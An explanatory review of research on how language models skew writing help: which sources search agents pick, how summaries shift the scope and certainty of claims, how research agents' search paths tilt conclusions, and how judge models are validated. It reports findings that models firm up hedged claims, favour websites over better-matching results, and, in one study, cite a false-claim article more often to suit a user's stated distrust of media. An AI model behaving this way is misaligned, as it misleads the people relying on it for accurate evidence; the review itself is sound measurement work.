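# How language models bias the choice of sources, summaries and the strength of claims

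## What is being measured, and how

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. The best known run inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that over a billion people use them, most often for help with writing. Much of that writing makes an argument, as in a student essay, a grant proposal or a review of the evidence on a drug. Researchers have started to test whether this help changes the argument. They find that it often does, though the biases they measure differ in direction.

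A language model ("model" from here on) can alter an argument at four steps:

- **Choosing sources.** The author asks for studies on a painkiller, and the model returns five out of several hundred.
- **Summarising.** The model shrinks each study to a paragraph, which means leaving most of it out.
- **Drafting.** The model turns notes, or just a question, into an argument.
- **Editing.** The author already has a text and asks the model to correct or improve it.

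Drafting and editing overlap in practice. When Abdulhai and colleagues gave 55 people a model to help write an essay, some asked it for ideas, some wrote an opening paragraph and let it finish, and some had it write everything. Twelve would not let it generate any of their essay. The order of the steps also matters, because an author who never saw a study cannot notice that the draft leaves it out.

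### How models learn and how they search

Developers first train a language model to predict which words come next in a text, using billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The resulting model can continue any text but does not yet work well as an assistant, so developers train it further on preferred answers. In the usual method, described in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a separate "reward model" learns from those rankings to score answers. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher. For mathematics and code, they can also reward answers that pass a check, but there is no equivalent check for whether a summary is cautious enough.

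Training on preferences is one way a model can pick up a habit of style. If raters slightly prefer one way of writing, training can turn that preference into a rule. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models standing in for human preferences chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time, and traces such leanings to the training data. The favored style can also be a cautious one. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in one widely used dataset of answers to prompts with images, rated by a model, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many cautious expressions ("appears to", "could be") as rejected answers of similar length. Both results concern the training signal, and a finished product may behave differently.

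A model with access to a search engine works in a loop. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a query and gets back up to ten results, each with a title, some content and a web address. It compares them with the request, then either selects some or searches again. A research agent repeats this loop over many steps, opens documents and writes a report with citations. What it finds early affects what it looks for next (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Search Shapes Conclusions*), so every citation can be accurate even when the set of documents is lopsided.

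### Scope, certainty, stance and calibration

A summary of a drug trial might include the sentence "In 62 adults, the drug may have reduced pain." A model can independently change the sentence's scope (the people, settings and times it covers) and its certainty (how sure it sounds).

| Sentence | Scope | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| In 62 adults, the drug may have reduced pain. | 62 adults, in the past | Tentative |
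| The drug may reduce pain. | People in general, now | Tentative |
| In 62 adults, the drug reduced pain. | 62 adults, in the past | Firm |
| The drug reduces pain. | People in general, now | Firm |

The last sentence is a generic, a claim about a whole category with no stated quantity or limit. "People benefit from a Mediterranean diet", an example from *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), could mean some people, most or all. Changing a finding from the past to the present tense also widens its scope, as does turning it into a recommendation ("doctors should prescribe the drug"). Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, count all three as broadening. They add that a broad claim is not wrong in itself. Science needs generalisations, but they become a problem when the evidence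 does not support them.

The certainty of a claim depends largely on small words. Hedges, such as "may" or "suggests", lower it, and boosters, such as "clearly" or "proves", raise it. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) draws on Ken Hyland's studies of academic prose to argue that hedges in research writing can be part of the claim itself rather than padding. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) notes that the normal number of hedges varies between disciplines and between sections of the same article. A count of hedges therefore means little without something to compare it with.

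Readers seem to respond differently to past-tense wording and to hedging. Peters and colleagues showed 432 people and two chatbots 18 research conclusions in varying wordings, and asked them to rate on five-point scales how widely each applied and how credible it was. Putting a generic into the past tense made it seem less widely applicable (by 0.36 points) but very slightly more credible (by 0.05). Adding a hedge lowered both ratings, applicability by 0.30 and credibility by 0.14. A single scale from "weak" to "strong" would not have shown this difference. The evidence is indirect, because how far readers believe a sentence is not quite the same as how sure it sounds.

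Stance is whether a text as a whole is for, against or neutral on some question. On whether clinics should offer the drug, one paragraph might read, "In 62 adults, the drug may have reduced pain. Clinics should offer it to patients who have run out of options." Another might read, "In 62 adults, the drug may have reduced pain. Clinics should wait for a larger trial." The factual sentence is identical in both, but the stance is reversed. Checking a draft sentence by sentence against its sources would find nothing wrong with either use of the trial.

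Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker turns out to be right, so it can't be judged from the text alone. A forecaster who is "90% sure" of each of a hundred claims is well calibrated if about ninety of them are true. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes expressed certainty from both calibration and truth, which are easy to confuse with it. If a model deletes "may" from the pain sentence and a later trial shows that the drug works, the model has still misreported the claim in the first trial's report.

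Calibration also differs from consistency, which means giving the same answer to the same input. A model that answered "likely" to everything would be perfectly consistent but useless. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts and had them pick a phrase for each from a fixed list running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The paper uses "calibration" more narrowly, to mean that the phrases follow the order of the numbers. The models mostly chose the same phrase when given the same forecast again, but their choices often broke the numerical order.

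### When an error is a bias

Suppose a model rewrites 100 sentences, making 15 more certain than the originals and 15 less certain. The rewriting is poor, but the errors roughly cancel. If the model instead makes 25 more certain and 5 less, it has altered the same number of sentences, but the bias is now systematic because most of the errors go in one direction. Belem and colleagues capture this distinction by counting upward and downward shifts separately as well as together. Either kind of error can mislead an author who reads a single summary, but only systematic errors push thousands of authors the same way.

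To see a lean, researchers need to know what an unbiased result would have looked like. They use three baselines.

The obvious baseline for summaries and rewrites is the source text, and any difference between its claims and those of the new version counts as a change. This measures only faithfulness. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the original conclusions were justified, so a summary that faithfully repeated an inflated claim would pass.

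Comparing a model with humans doing the same task shows how much change is ordinary. Every summary loses something, and people also exaggerate. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which around 30% of scientific findings were stated more strongly by the time they reached the media. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore also compared models with the expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after comments from an expert, and the researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments. If the human work is poor, matching it doesn't show that a model did the task well.

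When a model chooses between options, there is no original text to check its output against, so researchers need a matched alternative. If an agent picks more products from Amazon than from Walmart, Amazon's products may have been better or higher up the page. Song and colleagues paired items from different websites that met the same requirements, then ran each list of results repeatedly, rotating it so that every item appeared once in every position. Any remaining gap looks much more like a preference for the website, although two listings can meet the same requirements and still differ in other ways. For political questions, researchers can similarly give the model matching requests from opposite sides.

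### Judge models and human raters

Researchers must decide whether each rewrite sounds more certain than its source, often for thousands of pairs. Word lists are an inexpensive way to do this. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses one that counts "might" and "perhaps" as hedges and "clearly" and "definitely" as boosters, and skips a word when a negation comes just before it. But no such list would detect that a rewrite has dropped "in 62 adults". Human raters would notice the omission, but they are expensive, and they disagree so much on subtle questions that each text needs several of them. Many researchers therefore use a judge model, which scores or labels the texts in place of people.

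Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with human raters on a sample. Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare 240 pairs of texts for certainty. The raters agreed only weakly with one another, at about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge's verdicts correlated with the average human verdict at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual rater. The judge was therefore a better guide to the group's view than a typical rater, which is useful but a low standard. Agreement is higher on plainer questions. When Song and colleagues asked whether a search result met a stated requirement, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, at around 0.7 on a similar chance-corrected scale.

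A judge's agreement with humans can depend heavily on which humans did the rating, so a claim of agreement means little without that information. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had all scored for quality. One judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.55 and with the crowdworkers' at 0.04. Each crowdworker's scores predicted the others' quite well, so the crowdworkers were not clicking at random and were apparently rating something different from what the experts rated. Narayanan does not say which panel was right, and the panels also differed in procedure, because the experts had seen each other's scores before their final round.

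Correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores. A judge that scores every text exactly one point higher than the raters do still correlates perfectly with them. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found a similar leniency in all four judge models, which passed more answers as appropriate than the stricter clinician did on the same 50 items. When a source is compared with its rewrite, an error that affects both texts equally cancels out, but an error that favours text written by models does not. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes preferences of this sort, both for particular model families and for answers in a certain position. Belem and colleagues guarded against position effects by hiding which text was the original and running each comparison in both orders.

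Adding more LLM judges has limited benefit because the judges can share a bias. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used three judges from three companies to rate how wordy 25 models were. Their combined ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. In a small legal study, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09) on how comprehensive an answer was, but their ratings only weakly matched the human average. The judges' agreement doesn't show that they were right, but the weak match is hard to attribute to them alone, because the humans disagreed so much that their average is an unreliable standard.

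Small labelling errors can also flip a study's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. Even the best models they tested, now more than a year old, led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The risk of error was highest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, and high labelling accuracy did not eliminate it. A difference of a point or two may therefore be unreliable when the judge is imperfect, even though a large, lopsided effect can still hold.

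### Relative and absolute changes

Abdulhai and colleagues report that heavy use of a model led to "a nearly 70% increase" in essays that stayed neutral. This increase is relative, so its absolute size depends on the original share of neutral essays. In an invented example, a rise from 10 neutral essays in 100 to 17 is a 70% increase, and so is a rise from 40 to 68. The first is a rise of 7 percentage points and the second is a rise of 28.

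Several of these studies use odds ratios, which need the same care. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 50% chance has odds of 1. An odds ratio of 5 raises that 50% chance to 83%, which is only about 1.7 times as likely. The same odds ratio raises a 1% chance to 4.8%, which is nearly five times as likely but still rare.

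## Search agents that favour some websites over others

When an author asks a search agent for papers, the agent gets a page of results and picks a few. Song and colleagues tested whether the website a result comes from affects whether the agent picks it. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for scholarly papers. The scholarly searches matter most here because an author is likely to read and cite the papers the agent returns.

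Each agent could search at most twice before choosing, and was told to select every result that satisfied the request. It could not open the pages, so it had to judge each result by its title, web address and text snippet.

### From selections to a score

A request might be for research that compresses the language model BERT with a technique called a ternary network. A model splits the request into three requirements: compression, BERT and ternary networks. A judge model then reads each search result's title and snippet, with web addresses and site names removed, and marks which requirements the result meets. A result from arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers, and one from the blogging platform Medium form a matched pair if both cover compression and BERT but not ternary networks.

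The researchers rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position, which let them compare the arXiv and Medium results at the same position. For third place, for example, they checked whether the agent selected the arXiv result in the run where it came third, and whether it selected the Medium result in the run where that one came third. Selecting only the arXiv result is a win for arXiv, selecting only the Medium result is a loss, and selecting both or neither is a tie. A list of ten gives ten comparisons for the pair.

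Simply counting wins would be unfair to a website that mostly came up against strong rivals. The researchers therefore used a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that works much like chess ratings. It gives every website a rating, β, and finds the set of ratings that best fits all the wins and losses at once. Their version has an extra parameter, ν, for how common ties are. With the average website's rating set at zero, the preference score is:

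score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

The three terms in the second bracket are the relative chances of a win, a loss and a tie against an average website, so the score is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss. For a rating of 0.5 and a tie parameter of 1, e^0.5 is about 1.649 and e^0.25 is about 1.284, so the score is 0.649 / 3.933, or about 0.165. The agent would therefore select this website's results about 16.5 percentage points more often than an average website's when both meet the same requirements.

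A website counts as preferred or avoided only if its rating differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The rest count as neutral, which can mean there was too little data.

### Which websites the agents preferred

Every model preferred some websites and avoided others in all three kinds of search. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 12 models, in percentage points, for some of the websites that came up most often in scholarly searches.

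| Website | What it hosts | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology | Computational linguistics papers | +16 | +47 |
| PMLR | Machine-learning conference papers | +16 | +46 |
| arXiv | Papers that authors post, often before peer review | +16 | +34 |
| Springer | Journals and books | +6 | +25 |
| ScienceDirect | Journals and books | −1 | +18 |
| ResearchGate | Papers that researchers share | −11 | +19 |
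| Medium | Blog posts | −26 | −5 |
| YouTube | Videos | −34 | −10 |
| Reddit | Forum threads | −38 | −21 |

The models largely agreed on which websites to favour. Song and colleagues looked at the four most frequent websites in each of three kinds of search. Only two of those 12, Amazon and eBay, were preferred by at least one model and avoided by another. There was less agreement about the less frequent websites in scholarly search. Six models preferred Emergent Mind, a site that summarises AI papers, and three avoided it. Most of the less common websites were neither preferred nor avoided.

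All 12 models gave arXiv a higher score than ScienceDirect, although ScienceDirect's journals are peer-reviewed and many arXiv papers are not, so a preference for peer-reviewed work cannot explain the whole ranking. The subject may matter, because the paper's sample requests are all about machine learning, where researchers routinely post their work on arXiv. A search on medicine or history might produce a different order.

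Free access may also make a source more likely to be cited. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked academic references from ten models and found that 77% to 92% of the confirmed ones were open access, compared with roughly 50% to 55% of published research. The paper suggests that the models' training data contained more open-access literature. The confirmed references also tended to be heavily cited papers.

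*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found a related pattern in chat services, which cited pages from higher-ranked domains than those in their search results as a whole. The comparison was not between pages of equal relevance, so the better-known sites may have had better answers.

### When the worse result wins

A preference between equally good results does limited harm, so Song and colleagues also compared pairs in which one result met exactly one more requirement than the other. In cases where the agent selected only one of the two, it chose the worse result a median of 68% of the time when that result came from a preferred website and the better one came from an avoided website. The figure was 2% when the websites were swapped and 19% when both were neutral. In scholarly searches, the rate ranged across models from 48% to 70% when the worse result came from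 the preferred website, and from 1% to 9% when it came from the avoided one.

In the scholarly searches, an agent's choice of a source that met fewer requirements is less serious than it sounds. The model that extracted the requirements was told never to list "is a paper" among them, because every answer was supposed to be a paper. But the agents were searching the open web, which also returned blog posts, videos and forum threads. If a user asks for a study and the agent chooses a paper that covers two of the three topics over a Reddit thread that covers all three, the user may well be better off. Most models avoided only three of the 20 websites that appeared most often in these searches: Medium, Reddit and YouTube.

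The researchers also used the same runs both to classify the websites and to count the upsets, which may exaggerate the contrast. The differences between arXiv, Springer and ScienceDirect are harder to dismiss because all three host papers.

### Hiding and swapping the labels

An agent could favour arXiv over Medium because of the web address or because abstracts and blog posts are written differently. To separate the two effects, Song and colleagues replayed the saved searches for 11 of the models with the web addresses removed and the site names masked. Restoring this information raised the scores of preferred websites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided websites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models, the address alone accounted for over 80% of the change. Some gap between preferred and avoided websites remained even with the addresses and names hidden, which could reflect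 the style of the text or differences in quality that the requirements missed.

In a stricter test, the agent had to choose between two matched results, one from a preferred website and one from an avoided website. To isolate the effect of the address, the researchers then swapped the two addresses and left the text alone. In scholarly searches, agents chose a result 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it had the preferred address, and the effect was statistically clear for all 12 models. The effect was much larger for products, at 19 to 65 points.

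### How a website becomes a shortcut

Song and colleagues also showed one way a model could acquire such a preference. They attached the names of invented retailers, such as Kelto and Varnis, to real product listings and trained three small models to pick the better of two products. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model towards the better answer in each pair without a separate reward model. Every training answer was correct, because the better product met one more requirement than the other. The researchers varied only how often one retailer's name appeared on the better product.

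They then tested the models on pairs of products that met the same requirements. If a retailer's name had been on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models chose that retailer 70% to 75% of the time. If the name had been on the better product in only 20%, the models chose that retailer 24% to 29% of the time. With an even split in training, they chose it about half the time.

Rewarding a model for good choices is enough to make it favour a brand if one seller usually has the better goods. Real search results contain a similar pattern. Among the 20 websites that appeared most often in each model's scholarly searches, those whose results satisfied more requirements on average also tended to have higher preference scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This makes it plausible that models learned to use the website as a shortcut for judging quality, but it does not show that arXiv's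 advantage arose that way.

### What reduced the preference

Balanced training data worked best. Before the extra training, the same three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally suitable. After training on 5,000 pairs, exactly half of which had the better product on Amazon, they chose Amazon 50% to 52% of the time.

Most authors can't retrain a model, so the cheaper remedies matter too. The researchers had seen agents fill gaps in a listing with guesses about the seller, as when one agent picked a shirt because of "typical Walmart pricing". They had five models choose between a preferred and an avoided retailer, and tried three changes:

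- **Adding the same price to both listings** lowered the preferred retailer's share by 3 to 28 points.
- **Telling the model that the web address has no relation to price** changed almost nothing.
- **Telling the model that the avoided retailer is usually cheap** lowered the share by 7 to 23 points.

The last one only replaces one assumption with another, and it requires knowing which retailer the model avoids. Even the first left a lot of the preference in place. Qwen3.5-27B chose the preferred retailer 96% of the time before the price appeared and 94% of the time afterwards.

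Song and colleagues tested these remedies only on shopping. In a search for papers, the closest equivalent to adding a price would be giving the agent the full text instead of a snippet, but it isn't known whether that would help.

### The same content under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design, keeping the content the same and changing the name attached to it. For research papers, the researchers produced two paraphrases of the same title and abstract, labelled each with a different journal or conference, and had 12 models pick one for a university reading list. Health papers labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of their comparisons, while computer vision papers with the same label won only 19%. The models were therefore responding to a journal's field as well as its fame. However, they did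 not always prefer the more relevant label. For computational linguistics papers, they ranked the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* above a specialist conference on machine translation.

To test how models choose between news sources, Khan and colleagues used 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story, and asked each model to pick the article with the best journalistic standards. Most of the larger models chose right-leaning articles less often than left-leaning or centrist ones, and showing the outlets' names increased the gap. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices shifted with them, and models still picked right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Much of the apparent preference for left-leaning arguments is therefore a preference for certain outlets.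 Telling the models to ignore preconceptions about outlets did little to reduce this preference and sometimes increased it.

The smallest models chose more evenly. Song and colleagues similarly found stronger preferences in the newer Qwen and Llama models than in the older ones. Neither result suggests that the problem will disappear as models improve.

Khan and colleagues used fairly small models that are now old, but Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested six recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from a fixed set of ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones and one with a false claim or conspiracy theory. In the first three articles they cited, all six models favoured left-leaning publishers over right-leaning ones. GPT-6.1 Sol did so most strongly,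 citing about one more left-leaning than right-leaning article per answer. Hagar did not swap the publishers' names, so the preference could come from the articles themselves.

Information about the user had a much larger effect. Some chatbots store notes on their users. When Hagar added a one-line note that the user likes to read a particular publisher, that publisher became 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. Another note described a user who distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With that note, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article with the false claim in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while the three OpenAI models never cited it. An author could easily mistake such a citation for independent support, although citing an article is not the same as endorsing it.

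### Reputation or bias

Judging a source by its reputation is often reasonable. Someone who has read only a snippet doesn't know how a study was done, and the journal's name is some evidence of whether anyone checked it. This becomes a bias when the reader gives the name more weight than its predictive value justifies, or keeps relying on it after seeing better evidence.

Neither main study design can fully separate bias from a reasonable guess about quality. Song and colleagues matched results on what the snippets showed. If arXiv papers more often contain what a snippet leaves out, an agent that favours arXiv is making a good guess. Checking this would require opening the matched pages and judging which ones were better. Khan and colleagues used identical abstracts, so even a very slight preference can produce a 96% win rate. A lecturer with two equally promising abstracts might likewise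 take the one from the *New England Journal of Medicine* every time, because there is nothing else to go on.

Tests are more informative when the model has other evidence to weigh against the name. In the AllSides experiment, the models could read the articles, but the outlet's name still changed their choices. Inconsistency is another warning sign. Khan and colleagues found that models often treated a source differently when its age was given as "established in" a certain year rather than as the equivalent number of "years old". GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when shown its name, but 53% when shown its X handle.

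In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, each attributed to an invented source. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's claim appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. The second copy added no evidence, so the models were not judging reliability consistently.

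An instruction to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they combined extra training with a prompt about credibility, which reduced the effect of repetition by 78% in one small model when they compared government and social media sources.

They do not say which sources a model should favour. They point out that lobbyists can influence institutions, and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official account. An agent that ranks sources by standing could do the most harm to authors who argue against that account.

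## Research agents whose search path shifts the conclusion

A research agent's early choices influence its later ones, whereas a preference for certain websites affects one choice at a time. Suppose an author asks an agent whether a new painkiller works, and the first trial it opens is favourable. The agent searches for more on the drug's benefits, opens two more favourable trials and stops because the question looks settled, so its report leaves out the unfavourable trials.

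Checking the citations would not reveal the problem, because a claim can match its cited source even if that source is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *DeepFact*). Catching this takes knowledge of the wider literature, and even specialists find it hard. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among sentences from research reports, and PhD-level experts working in their own fields judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

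### The pool and the documents read

Xiao and colleagues measure the problem by fixing in advance the documents an agent could read, which they call the candidate pool. Each document has a score between −1 and +1, where the sign shows which side it supports and the size shows how strongly. The average score over the whole pool is the evidence direction that a representative search should recover. The "Opened Mean" is the average over only the documents the agent read.

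Suppose a pool holds ten studies, six scoring +1 and four scoring −1. The pool average is (6 − 4) / 10, or 0.2, which is weak support. An agent that opens three of the favourable studies and one of the unfavourable ones gets an average of (3 − 1) / 4, or 0.5. Although nothing it read was false, the evidence looks more than twice as favourable as it is.

Ranking sensitivity measures how much the order of the search results changes the agent's estimate. The researchers run the search twice on the same pool of documents, once with the supporting ones ranked first and once with the opposing ones first, and take the absolute difference between the two estimates. If the agent in the example got 0.5 with the first order and −0.5 with the second, its ranking sensitivity would be 1.0, out of a maximum of 2.

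The pool average is a convenient target, but it can differ from the truth about the drug because it counts every document equally. A tiny trial matters as much as a large one, and an agent that sensibly read only the best trials could look biased. Xiao and colleagues note that the method would also work with weights for quality, as long as someone sets them beforehand.

### Correcting the average

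Their correction, called CESS, starts with a guess about the documents the agent never opened. A statistical model predicts every document's score before the search begins. Whenever the agent opens a document, the method compares the real score with the prediction and uses the error to adjust the average. Errors on documents that the agent was unlikely to choose count for more, because they stand in for similar documents that it probably missed. The formula is:

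estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Y − m) / (N × p × s)

Here m is the predicted score of a document the agent opened, Y is its real score, and m̄ is the average prediction over all N documents in the pool. The agent opens one document per round, for at most K rounds. p is the probability that the agent would select that document in that round, and s is the probability that the search would reach that round. The sum runs over the opened documents.

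In the ten-study example, suppose the model predicts 0 for every study and the search always lasts four rounds, so s is 1. In each round, the agent has a 12.5% chance of choosing any given favourable study and a 6.25% chance of choosing any given unfavourable one. A favourable study adds 1 / (10 × 0.125), or 0.8, to the sum, and an unfavourable one subtracts 1 / (10 × 0.0625), or 1.6. With three favourable studies and one unfavourable one, the estimate is (2.4 − 1.6) / 4, which equals the pool average of 0.2.

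The estimate in this example was exactly right because the agent opened the most likely mix of studies. If it had opened two of each, the estimate would have been −0.4, and four favourable studies would have given 0.8. The formula is right on average over many searches, but the estimate from a single short search can be far off. CESS therefore pulls the estimate part of the way back towards the average prediction. On the medical questions, CESS kept about 55% of the adjustment.

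The guarantee holds only if the system logs the selection and stopping probabilities and every document has some chance of being chosen in every round. When the agent can't reach part of the pool, CESS gives a range instead of a single number, and the range widens quickly. If a fifth of the documents are out of reach, the range covers 0.4 points on a 2-point scale. In a simulation where the choice of document was fully predictable, the agent could reach only 3.6% of the pool on average, and the typical range covered about 1.93 points. A range that wide nearly always contains the right answer but rules out very few others.

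### How well the correction worked

The main test used 200 questions from MS2, a collection of medical systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies. Each study's score showed whether the outcome went up or down, not whether patients benefited. Two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, each searched for four rounds.

In a second test, the researchers ran a public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 debate claims from the PERSPECTRUM dataset. They kept the agent's planning and writing but replaced its web search with a fixed set of documents. Their main analysis used only the first two documents the agent selected. The table gives the average error against the pool average and the ranking sensitivity, and lower is better for both.

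| Estimate | Medical: error | Medical: sensitivity | Public agent: error | Public agent: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with averaging what the agent read, CESS reduced the error by 9.2% on the medical questions and by 60.1% for the public agent. It reduced ranking sensitivity by 39.4% and 87.2%, respectively. For the public agent, the prediction made before the search was already almost as accurate as CESS, so most of the improvement came from ignoring the search rather than correcting it. The medical result is smaller but better evidence for the method, because there CESS was more accurate than either the prediction or the documents the agent read.

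Simpler methods sometimes did better than CESS. In searches of up to ten rounds on the same 36 claims, the researchers took the average of the documents read and moved it three quarters of the way towards the typical answer for other questions. This gave an error of 0.243, compared with 0.310 for CESS, but CESS was less sensitive to the order of the results.

The uncorrected figures show that the search path can strongly affect what an agent reads. In the ten-round searches, reversing the order of the results moved the average of the documents read by 0.96, nearly half the scale. Reading more reduced the average error from 0.84 after one round to 0.41 after ten. The public agent's paired searches began with the same query, but 64% of the pairs had produced different queries by the fourth round and 75% had led to a different sequence of documents. But the researchers had deliberately put one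 side first, so an ordinary results page would probably have a smaller effect.

An author can't apply CESS to a finished report, because users of commercial research agents have neither a list of everything the agent could have found nor the probabilities of its choices. Developers could log both for a closed collection, such as a database of trials, but on the open web nobody knows the full set of available sources.

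### Why a corrected estimate does not measure the search

A good correction removes the effect of the agent's search path, so the corrected results can't show how large that effect was. The agent that got 0.5 with favourable studies first got −0.5 with unfavourable studies first, so the order of the results changed its conclusion by 1.0. If CESS works perfectly, it corrects both figures to 0.2, and comparing the corrected figures would wrongly suggest that the order made no difference. Xiao and colleagues prove that the same problem affects any estimate whose expected value equals the pool average under every search policy.

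To measure the effect of a search policy, researchers have to change the policy and compare the results. Xiao and colleagues ran 4,800 searches on 200 medical questions with the same two models. In half of the searches the agent chose which documents to read, and in the other half it read documents drawn uniformly at random. They also varied when the search stopped, which was either after ten rounds or when the agent chose, after about five rounds on average. They ran every combination three times per question.

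Letting the agent choose the documents had a fairly repeatable effect. On a scale where 1 means that the differences between questions came out the same in each run and 0 means that they were noise, document selection scored about 0.68 for both models, while stopping early scored only about 0.10. An agent's choice of documents therefore tends to push the conclusion on a given question in a consistent direction. The low score for stopping early could mean that its effect varies from run to run or that it shifted every question by a similar amount, so it doesn't show that stopping early is harmless. Xiao and colleagues do not report the average size of either effect, so it is unclear how far the agents' choices moved the conclusions.

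The experiment also confirmed the point about correction. Differences between CESS estimates correlated only weakly (0.27 and 0.24) with the selection effects the researchers observed directly.

### One-sided reports from commercial agents

Users of commercial products see only the finished report. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited such reports with 303 questions, including 168 on contested issues from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments for and against. They collected the answers through the products' public web pages, and the results describe the products as of 27 August 2025. GPT-5, acting as judge, split each answer into statements and labelled each as agreeing with the opinion implied in the question, disagreeing with it or neutral.

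An answer counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement on each side. The table shows how often answers to the debate questions were one-sided, and gives two measures of sourcing across all questions. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the cited statement. An unsupported statement is a relevant statement that none of the listed sources support.

| Research agent | One-sided answers | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
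|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 63.1% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 62.1% | 90.2% |

In a revised version of the paper, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues added another You.com agent, ARI, which gave no one-sided answers. It listed about 199 sources per answer, far more than any other agent, but its citation accuracy was only 39.3%, so balanced answers can still cite sources inaccurately. The research agents' answers did sound less confident than those of some ordinary AI search tools. At most 20% of their answers on debate questions were both one-sided and written in the most confident tone, compared with 82% for Perplexity's standard search.

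Some of these figures may be unreliable. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in the text but ten percentage points higher in its table. Perplexity's results are hard to reconcile, because more than half of its citations reportedly supported their statements, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support from any listed source. The researchers compared the judge with human raters on confidence (a correlation of 0.72) and factual support (0.62), but they report no such check for the labels used to calculate the one-sidedness figures.

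Under this definition of one-sidedness, even a long report counts as balanced if it contains one opposing sentence. This favours GPT-5, whose answers averaged 142 statements. An answer made up entirely of neutral statements, however, counts as one-sided. Gemini and Copilot had the highest one-sided rates of the five, and the judge rated only about 13% of their statements as relevant. Their answers therefore had roughly three to five relevant statements each, and some may have contained little support for either side.

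### When one-sidedness is a fault

If the evidence points one way, an accurate report will too. If nine studies score +1 and one scores −1, the average is 0.8, and a report that gave each side half the space would mislead. But a report could pass DeepTRACE's test by giving the tenth study a single sentence, so lopsided evidence fully excuses a failing report only when there is nothing credible on the other side. That should rarely be true of ProCon's questions, because ProCon picks topics that people dispute, although a dispute can persist after the evidence has become clear. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did not assess whether the answers were right, so their figures don't show whether a lopsided report reflects the literature.

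The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Someone who asks this is requesting reasons for one side, as a debater preparing a speech would, and an agent that supplies them has arguably done its job. But a person who already believes the premise might ask the same question and mistake the answer for a survey of the evidence.

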